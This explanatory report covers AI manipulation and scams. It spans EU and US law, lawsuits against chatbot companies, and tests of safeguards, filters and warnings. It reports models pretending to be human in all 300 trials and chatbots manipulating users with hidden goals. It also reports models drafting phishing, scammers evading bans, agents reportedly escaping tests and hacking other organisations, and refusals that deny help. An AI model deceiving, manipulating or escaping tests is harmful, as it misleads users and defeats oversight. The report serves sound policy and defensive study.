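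### One chatbot the bans catch and one they don't

Suppose the retired woman's bank instructs its chatbot to pick out customers over 70 and move their life savings into a very risky fund. The chatbot falsely tells them that no scheme insures their deposits and that the offer closes tonight.

The false claim is a deceptive technique, and the deadline is a manipulative one. A customer who thinks her deposit is unprotected can't make an informed decision, and losing her life savings would be a severe and lasting harm. Article 5(1)(b) probably fits best because the chatbot targets older people. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that targets older people with deceptive investment schemes.

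The bank could face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The company that supplied the chatbot also has duties. The Commission expects suppliers to build in reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to prohibit such misuse in their contracts.

Now suppose she talks in the evenings to a companion chatbot whose warm manner makes her want to talk for longer. It doesn't deceive her, and she isn't becoming dependent on it. The Commission says the bans don't cover a companion like this, because it isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A companion that used emotional cues to make her dependent, creating a risk of suicidal behaviour, could be banned. The two products might look almost identical, so a regulator would need evidence about their effects on users.

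That evidence is hard to get when harm builds up slowly. The manipulative goodbyes in the companion-app experiments kept people for a minute or two, which is probably too little to count as significant harm unless someone shows that repetition leads to dependence. Krook (2025) accepts that the Act covers cumulative harm but argues that it is unlikely to prevent harm from long, manipulative conversations. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a consumer organisation's report based partly on tests of Replika, Character.ai and Snapchat's My AI, also finds gaps in EU law.

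A harder case is the chatbot in Google DeepMind's experiments that was given a hidden goal but told not to lie. The European Commission says lawful persuasion includes explaining what the system is trying to achieve, and this chatbot hid its goal. But the Commission also says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. EU consumer law may be more useful here, since it doesn't require significant harm. Under that law, even accurate information can be misleading if the way it is presented distorts the customer's decision.

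Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This newer ban is easier to apply because regulators don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed.

### Duties on the companies that train models

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, which can serve many products. Companies that train the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and they can sign a voluntary code to show how they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

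The code mainly covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. One woman losing her savings would not be a systemic risk, but a model that could cause thousands of people to lose theirs might pose one.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company to report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The reports go to regulators, and the code gives the victim no right to see them or to receive compensation.

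Since 2 August 2026, chatbots must also make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. Users who are distressed or becoming attached to a chatbot may need repeated reminders, not just a notice at the start of each conversation, according to *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

### Enforcement in Europe at the end of 2026

National regulators are mainly responsible for enforcing the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Member states had until August 2025 to name these regulators, but Denmark still hadn't done so a year later, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T.

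The Commission supervises general-purpose models and, since 2 August 2026, has been able to inspect them, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its staff is small for this task. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. A few days later, the Commission announced 38 more staff for its AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

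The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027 over AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only asked the companies for information.

Fines under the AI Act don't compensate victims, who have to sue under other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss. Someone made ill by a companion chatbot might therefore claim compensation under it, but the retired woman would have to rely on consumer, contract or financial law to recover her savings.

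### What a victim can claim in the United States

American plaintiffs have mostly used four kinds of claim:

- **Product liability.** The product had a defective design, or the company failed to warn about a danger, and this caused an injury. In many states the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, but may have to show that a safer design was possible.
- **Negligence.** The company owed people reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused harm that it could have foreseen.
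- **Consumer protection.** The company misled customers or treated them unfairly. State attorneys general can bring these cases themselves, and many states also let customers sue.
- **Privacy.** The company collected or used personal data unlawfully, for example by taking a child's data without a parent's consent.

Product liability and negligence claims both require proof that the chatbot caused the injury. Causation is especially hard to prove after a suicide, because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ends other people's liability. Plaintiffs try to overcome this by arguing that the company could have foreseen the death. Neither type of claim usually covers a purely financial loss, so the retired woman would have a stronger case suing her bank for misrepresentation or consumer fraud.

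### Section 230 and free speech

Two defences can end a case before the plaintiff sees the company's internal documents. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Because of this law, a person defamed in a Facebook post generally can't sue Facebook.

A chatbot company has a weaker claim to this protection because its own model writes the replies, and the law doesn't protect anyone who helped create the content. The company can argue that the words ultimately come from the user's prompt and from other people's writing in the training data. This argument is somewhat stronger for Character.ai because users create many of its characters. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI, but their opinion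 doesn't bind courts.

The other defence is the First Amendment, which protects speech and the public's right to receive it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a reference book to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue the publisher, partly because product liability law covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book. If courts treated a chatbot's replies like the contents of a book, many injured users would lose for the same reason.

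In Megan Garcia's case against Character.ai over her son's death, the company argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, said she was not prepared to accept this at that stage. She let the product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas in the chatbot's output. This was a trial judge's preliminary ruling, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties settled.

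Design is difficult to separate from expression when the product consists of words. An age check is clearly part of the design. Sycophancy also results from design choices, but the user experiences it only through what the chatbot writes.

### Settlements and pending cases

*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companion chatbot companies had settled five wrongful-death cases by August 2026. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial, but it doesn't establish whether the company was at fault or what the law requires of other companies.

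Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.ai in January 2026. Passages of the complaint made public in October allege that the company's chatbots encouraged users, including children, to starve or injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The conversations date from 2025, and the company has since restricted open-ended chats for minors. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour.

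In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states coordinated their cases and use the same lawyers, and that the suits contain long identical passages.

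The states' main charge is that OpenAI said ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say it gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, encouraged suicide and violence, and reinforced delusions. They also allege that OpenAI manipulated users and made them dependent, citing ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence. They further accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act, while Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

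The states gain legal advantages by focusing on OpenAI's own promises. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. The states may also be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. They still have to show that the promises were misleading, and OpenAI could raise both defences against their legal claims about ChatGPT's design.

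The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and says no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares the suits to an earlier consumer-protection campaign that won $942 million from Meta. The Canadian province of British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September.

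Many of the private suits against OpenAI in California now form one coordinated proceeding. Four more, filed on the same day as the states' suits, may join it. Florida's case and the eight new state cases will go through nine state courts, which could reach different conclusions about similar conduct.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena demands evidence and is not a finding of wrongdoing. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC's main statute, so they depend on the agency to enforce it.

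### State laws on companion chatbots

California and New York have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots. These laws set out a few duties in advance, so a court doesn't have to work out what reasonable care would have required.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | When a reasonable person might think it is human | At the start, and every three hours in a continuing conversation |
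| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol that detects the risk and refers users to crisis services |
| Who can sue | A person injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| What they can win | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court order | A penalty of up to $15,000 a day |

California also has rules for users the company knows are minors. By default, the chatbot must remind them every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The company must also take measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

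Mills points out that Californians can sue without waiting for a regulator. They still have to show that a violation of one of these rules injured them. A company with a published but ineffective suicide protocol might comply with much of the law, and a victim's family would then have to rely on negligence or product liability.

Both laws exclude ordinary customer-service chatbots, so they wouldn't help the retired woman against her bank. Neither law prohibits flattery or clingy responses when a user says goodbye. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision.

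### Do these laws and lawsuits threaten speech or useful products?

A company that fears being sued over any conversation about suicide might program its chatbot to give a helpline number and end the chat. That could harm people who find it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a person. Stricter rules for minors may also lead companies to check everyone's age, which would make it harder for adults to ask sensitive questions anonymously.

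Vague laws make companies even more cautious. FPF calls parts of the EU's bans highly subjective, and a company can't easily know in advance when influence becomes "material distortion".

Defenders of these laws can point out that most of the duties don't forbid a subject or an opinion. California and New York require companies to identify their chatbots as AI and to have a plan for users in danger. The European Commission says the ban doesn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because it isn't likely to cause significant harm. In negligence cases, courts can consider a product's benefits when deciding whether a precaution was reasonable.

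These answers are more convincing for some legal claims than for others. Requiring a company to stop a chatbot from continuing a romantic role-play with a user it knows to be 14 would restrict very little useful speech. Holding the company liable whenever a user acts on an overly agreeable reply would restrict much more, because agreement is often correct and the company can't know every user's circumstances.

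OpenAI says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Common rules would be more predictable than verdicts from nine state courts. But someone who has already been injured can't wait for new rules, and lawsuits can uncover internal documents that help legislators write better ones.

### When the wrongdoer is a scammer abroad

A romance scammer is clearly responsible for the victim's loss, and fraud is a crime almost everywhere. The EU's bans can also apply, and the Commission's examples include a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative to run a scam. But a fine based on annual turnover has little effect on a criminal syndicate in Myanmar. Police have to identify its members and get help from the local government, and by then the money may have passed through several cryptocurrency accounts.

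The victim may therefore look for someone else to sue, such as the company whose model the scammer used. She would first have to find out which model it was, and even then, the scammer may only have asked it to translate a friendly message. American courts often decline to hold a company liable for a customer's crime unless the company could have foreseen the crime and had a duty to prevent it. If the scammer ran an open model on his own computer, its developer couldn't have seen the messages. The EU's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to the bans in Article 5, but those bans are little help to the victim if the developer took reasonable precautions before release.

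In the United States, Section 230 will usually protect the social network or dating site where the victim and scammer met from liability, because the scammer supplied the messages, even if a model wrote them for him.

That leaves the bank as a possible source of compensation. American federal rules on electronic payments protect customers mainly against transfers they didn't authorise, but victims of romance-baiting usually make the payments themselves. Britain has required banks to reimburse many such victims since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. But the rule doesn't cover payments sent abroad or made in cryptocurrency, which is how many of these victims pay.

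## Which safeguards protect people, and how well do they work?

Several safeguards work well in experiments. Telling a chatbot to stick to the truth made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and on-screen warnings removed most of a manipulative chatbot's effect on its users' beliefs. But both only work if whoever runs the chatbot cooperates, and a scammer or a dishonest company won't. Romance scams are especially hard to stop because most of the conversation looks like friendship.

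### Refusals and rules about truth

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this works best when the harmful purpose is obvious from the request. In the simulation described earlier, safeguards stopped the leading commercial models from running a whole romance scam. But Heiding and colleagues easily got models to write phishing emails, and no model refused to research their targets. They suspect that refusals are weaker when a model works as an agent with tools such as web search. Looking someone up is also an ordinary request, which recruiters and conference organisers make for good reasons.

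A request that looks harmless can help a scam because the model has no access to the plan behind it. To build trust, a scammer sends messages to say good morning, ask how a daughter's exam went and sympathise about a bad day at work. A shy person writing to a new partner might ask a chatbot for the same messages. If a senior scammer later takes over to collect the money, the model may never receive any text about investing.

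A rule against false statements can prevent some manipulation that refusals miss. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When the instructions allowed lying, the models could substantially raise belief in the theory. Participants also rated the models that promoted a theory as more informative than those that debunked it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information sharply reduced the effect on belief, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

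A refusal learned in training stays in the model whichever company uses it, but a deployer can delete an instruction from its own system prompt. Neither safeguard does much to prevent one-sided selling. In Google DeepMind's finance experiments, a chatbot instructed not to deceive people still got far more of them to switch funds than the written cards did. A bank can recommend its own fund using only true statements, whereas it is hard to argue for a conspiracy theory without saying something false.

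### Filters that read the conversation

A content filter is a separate program that checks messages and flags the ones that break a rule. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that large companies offer to developers. They thought it unethical to send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations. Each lasted seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Experts on these scams checked 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if any message in it set off the filter.

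| Type of conversation (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters correctly detected none of the 250 romance-baiting conversations. Gressel and colleagues read the conversations that had been flagged and found that every flag was for the wrong reason. In one, OpenAI's filter had classified an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

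OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly look for abusive language, so their failure doesn't show that detecting fraud is impossible. Llama Guard's results are more informative. It caught nearly all the tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but the friendly chats contained no such cues. The test was also hard because the conversations covered only contact and trust-building, before anyone asked for money.

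OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting conversations and only one of the ordinary ones. This difference may not be a usable signal, because a filter has many chances to make a mistake in a conversation of 210 to 350 turns.

Gressel and colleagues suggest analysing whole conversations for a typical pattern, such as fast-growing intimacy followed by a turn to money. An AI company may see only the first half of this pattern if human scammers take over to get the money. But workers in scam compounds often paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT to get a reply, which gives OpenAI more evidence than a single translation request would.

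### Bans and shared warnings

A company that finds a scam in its records can close the accounts involved, as OpenAI does with scam networks that use ChatGPT. This interrupts the scam, but the scammers can open new accounts. Of the 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI, 30 said that workers were told to use ChatGPT through a VPN, software that hides a user's location. Blocking a country or an IP address is therefore unlikely to keep them out for long.

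Sharing warnings between companies could help when scammers use several models, because each company sees only its own part of the operation. It wouldn't help against someone running an open model on private hardware, as the phishing researchers in Braunschweig did.

Monitoring may still deter some scammers. The insiders described strict orders to avoid Chinese models because their bosses feared surveillance by the Chinese government. The syndicates apparently didn't consider American companies much of a threat.

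### Testing a model before release

AI companies can also test whether a new model is dangerously good at manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

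DeepMind labels this level exploratory, and its wording doesn't specify how large a "substantial" change is. The company bases its tests on experiments like the Gemini 3 Pro ones described earlier. King says DeepMind is still working out how to test higher-stakes topics, such as deeply held personal beliefs, without harming participants. It also plans to study manipulation through sound, images and video, and manipulation by AI agents.

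Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses harmful manipulation and includes testing by outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none on manipulation.

Even a well-measured threshold would do little to protect the retired woman. For a model that reaches the manipulation level, DeepMind recommends, among other precautions, stronger security against theft by criminals and insiders, and the April 2026 edition of the framework raised the level of security it recommends. But her bank would be a paying customer and wouldn't need to steal the model. That edition also added lower warning levels, partly to catch harm that is "significant but not severe". According to Rijo, these cover weapons and a model's capacity for stealth. Manipulation has no lower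 level, so the framework is designed for harm on a much larger scale than the loss of one person's savings.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to DeepMind's document. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These measures can address ordinary misuse that falls far below a threshold for severe harm. But investigations start only after someone has begun misusing a model, whereas developers can test before release whether a new model is more manipulative than the last one.

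### Disclosure, crisis responses and age checks

A language model posing as an online friend may keep pretending to be human even when asked whether it is a machine. Gressel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, each playing the human character from their seven-day experiment. They asked each model five questions, ranging from "Are you a bot?" to an appeal to the ethics of deceiving people, and repeated each question 20 times. In all 300 cases, the model kept up the pretence.

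The models had instructions to pose as human, so the test shows that a scammer could switch off this safeguard, but not what an ordinary chatbot would answer. A notice displayed by the app would be harder to remove, and European law now requires companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI. But if a scammer pastes text from ChatGPT into WhatsApp, the recipient won't see ChatGPT's notice.

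Gressel and colleagues suggest that users could test their online friends with tasks such as counting or spatial puzzles, which people solve more reliably than models do. These tests will become less useful as models improve. They also can't expose a human scammer who gets help from a model, as most of the compound workers did.

Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine corrects the false belief that it is a person, so disclosure matters most in romance scams. It seems to protect people less against flattery. In the experiments on sycophancy, people who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less but were influenced just as much. The retired woman already knows that her bank's chatbot is a machine, so she would learn more from a notice that the bank earns money when she moves her savings.

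Safeguards for people in distress work inconsistently. In the logs from people who had come to harm, the chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, often failed to discourage self-harm or direct users to help. MIT Media Lab tested ten newer models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 measures of good and bad behaviour. On mental and emotional health, the models showed desirable behaviours, such as encouraging healthy coping, in 79.1% of tests.

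The models were worse at avoiding undesirable behaviours, which they did in 53.1% of tests across all subjects and 44.6% of tests for psychological outcomes. In emotional conversations, they avoided pet names and terms of endearment only 13.3% of the time. A chatbot can therefore recommend a therapist and still encourage the user to depend on the chatbot. A finished product may behave better or worse than the model alone because of its system prompt, memory and filters.

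Age checks are supposed to give minors a safer version of a chatbot, but they only help if that version is safer. MIT Media Lab adapted each situation to a teenager and to an adult, and found that models were 20 percentage points less likely to give the teenager emotional support without also encouraging dependence. Knowing or guessing a user's age apparently isn't enough to make a model more careful, so the company has to change what the product does for minors.

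Age checks can also cause problems. A company can ask for an identity document, which takes away adults' anonymity, or it can estimate age from what people write. If its estimates were wrong as often as GPT-4's were in the Reddit study described earlier, it would treat many adults as children and fail to identify many children.

Break reminders are easier to provide, but they may come too late to help. California requires one every three hours, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night might never see it. The reminders also don't stop companion apps from responding manipulatively when users say goodbye.

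### Warnings during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed disclosure. Its 488 American participants each chose a subject and exchanged at least seven messages with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering users towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money.

For 238 of the participants, a notice interrupted the conversation after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. A tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who clicked on the reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

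Participants rated a belief related to the subject from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests the true reduction could be from about 60% to nearly 100%.

The warnings seem to have worked without making people argumentative. Warned participants showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in twenty. They rated the chatbot as much less ethical and reliable than the other participants did. The warnings had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow its advice.

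These warnings relied on information that would rarely be available in real life. Before each reply, the chatbot had to record the tactic and hidden aim behind it, and the interface displayed this record. For the retired woman to get such warnings, her bank would have to install a tool that exposed the bank's own instructions to the chatbot.

A third-party tool would have to recognise manipulation from the text alone. Smith and colleagues tested a language model on this task using 100 replies, and it agreed with human readers barely more than it would by chance (0.01 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two human readers agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49), so part of the problem is that people don't reliably agree on what counts as manipulation.

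Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results don't show how the warnings would affect people's response to good advice. If the warnings worked by making people distrust everything the chatbot said, they would also have stopped an honest chatbot from correcting a mistake. Including a group that was warned about an honest chatbot would have shown how much harm a false alarm does.

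The "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment described earlier had a much weaker effect, if any, than the warnings in the DISARM study. The labels told readers that someone had paid, whereas the warnings explained how each reply was meant to influence them. The studies also measured different outcomes, choices in one and beliefs in the other. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's bias backfired because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

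The experiment also lasted only one session, and people tend to stop noticing warnings they see every day. In early interviews with 12 people, participants found a panel that listed every tactic in detail overwhelming and rarely used it, so the researchers replaced it with the shorter summary.

### Using models to detect phishing

A model can check an email and warn the recipient about it before they read it. Heiding and colleagues had two models from 2024 rate how suspicious 381 emails seemed, and counted an email as flagged if it scored above 50%.

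| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, for the study's participants | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2% to 50%, depending on which model wrote them |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |

Claude detected 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails, which is the paper's headline detection rate. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing, which the researchers had expected to be the easiest kind to detect.

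The claim of no false alarms rests on only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still get through 18 without a mistake about one time in twenty. Most people would switch off a filter that bad within days, so this one needs a much larger test on normal mail before anyone relies on it. The AI-written emails also came from the researchers' own software and may have shared features that made them easier to spot. Claude often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, and a criminal writing from a stolen account would not raise that suspicion.

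Models detected more phishing when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what it was for. But with the more direct question, Mistral's model wrongly flagged many legitimate emails. The models also gave sensible advice about suspicious emails, such as checking the request through another channel.

Screening a thousand emails cost between $3 and $9, compared with about $30 for writing a thousand personalised ones in Braunschweig. But a defender has to screen legitimate mail too. If one email in a hundred is phishing, screening costs between 30 and 90 cents for each phishing email, compared with the three cents it costs a criminal to write one. Heiding and colleagues still estimate that most of the models would prevent larger losses than they cost to run.

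### Training people and hiding their data

Phishing training is common, but Heiding and colleagues doubt that it will protect people well enough against emails written by AI. They cite research showing that employees pay little attention to training and soon forget it, and that the material quickly goes out of date. The Braunschweig experiment can't show whether training helps, because all the staff had received training material. Czybik and colleagues recommend including personalised phishing in the training, since an employee who has learned to look for clumsy mass emails may not suspect an invitation about her own research.

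They also recommend limiting the available personal information that someone could link to an email address. Their software found nothing useful about nearly half of the staff, so it couldn't write them personalised messages. Removing an address from public pages, or using a separate one there, might therefore prevent this kind of attack.

Deleting only part of a long public profile might not help, since the people with the longest profiles clicked least often. Many people, including researchers who want others to contact them, also can't remove their information from the web without harming their work.

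Czybik and colleagues also recommend limiting the damage after someone makes a mistake, as the retired doctor's bank did when it blocked a scammer's charge. A check on the payment works whether a person or a model wrote the message. It works less well against romance-baiting, where the victim makes the transfer herself and may insist on it when the bank calls.

### What the safeguards cost

Few chatbot conversations involve scams, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent users. Suppose a company checks 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 belong to romance scams. A detector that catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations would find 900 scams and flag about 100,000 innocent conversations. These rates are invented, and 90% is optimistic, since the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested correctly detected no romance-baiting.

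How much the errors matter depends on what the company does next. Closing 100,000 innocent accounts would be indefensible. If staff reviewed the conversations first, they would avoid most wrongful bans, but they would also read the private messages of people who had done nothing wrong. A short on-screen warning barely inconveniences an innocent user, but it does nothing to stop a scammer who is using the chatbot himself.

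Detecting a pattern that develops over weeks also requires a company to keep and analyse weeks of conversation. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a database of this material would be valuable to a blackmailer or an advertiser. Running the detector on the user's device would reduce this risk, but a scammer could disable it.

Refusals take help away from people who need it. MIT Media Lab counts offering a diagnosis or recommending medication without a clinician as harmful. This is the main reason models avoided harmful behaviour in only 34.9% of its tests on physical health. A model that refused to discuss symptoms would score better, but it would be less useful to someone who can't see a doctor for weeks. Similarly, a chatbot that refused to translate affectionate messages would inconvenience some scammers, who could switch to another translator, but it would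 also deny help to couples who don't share a language.
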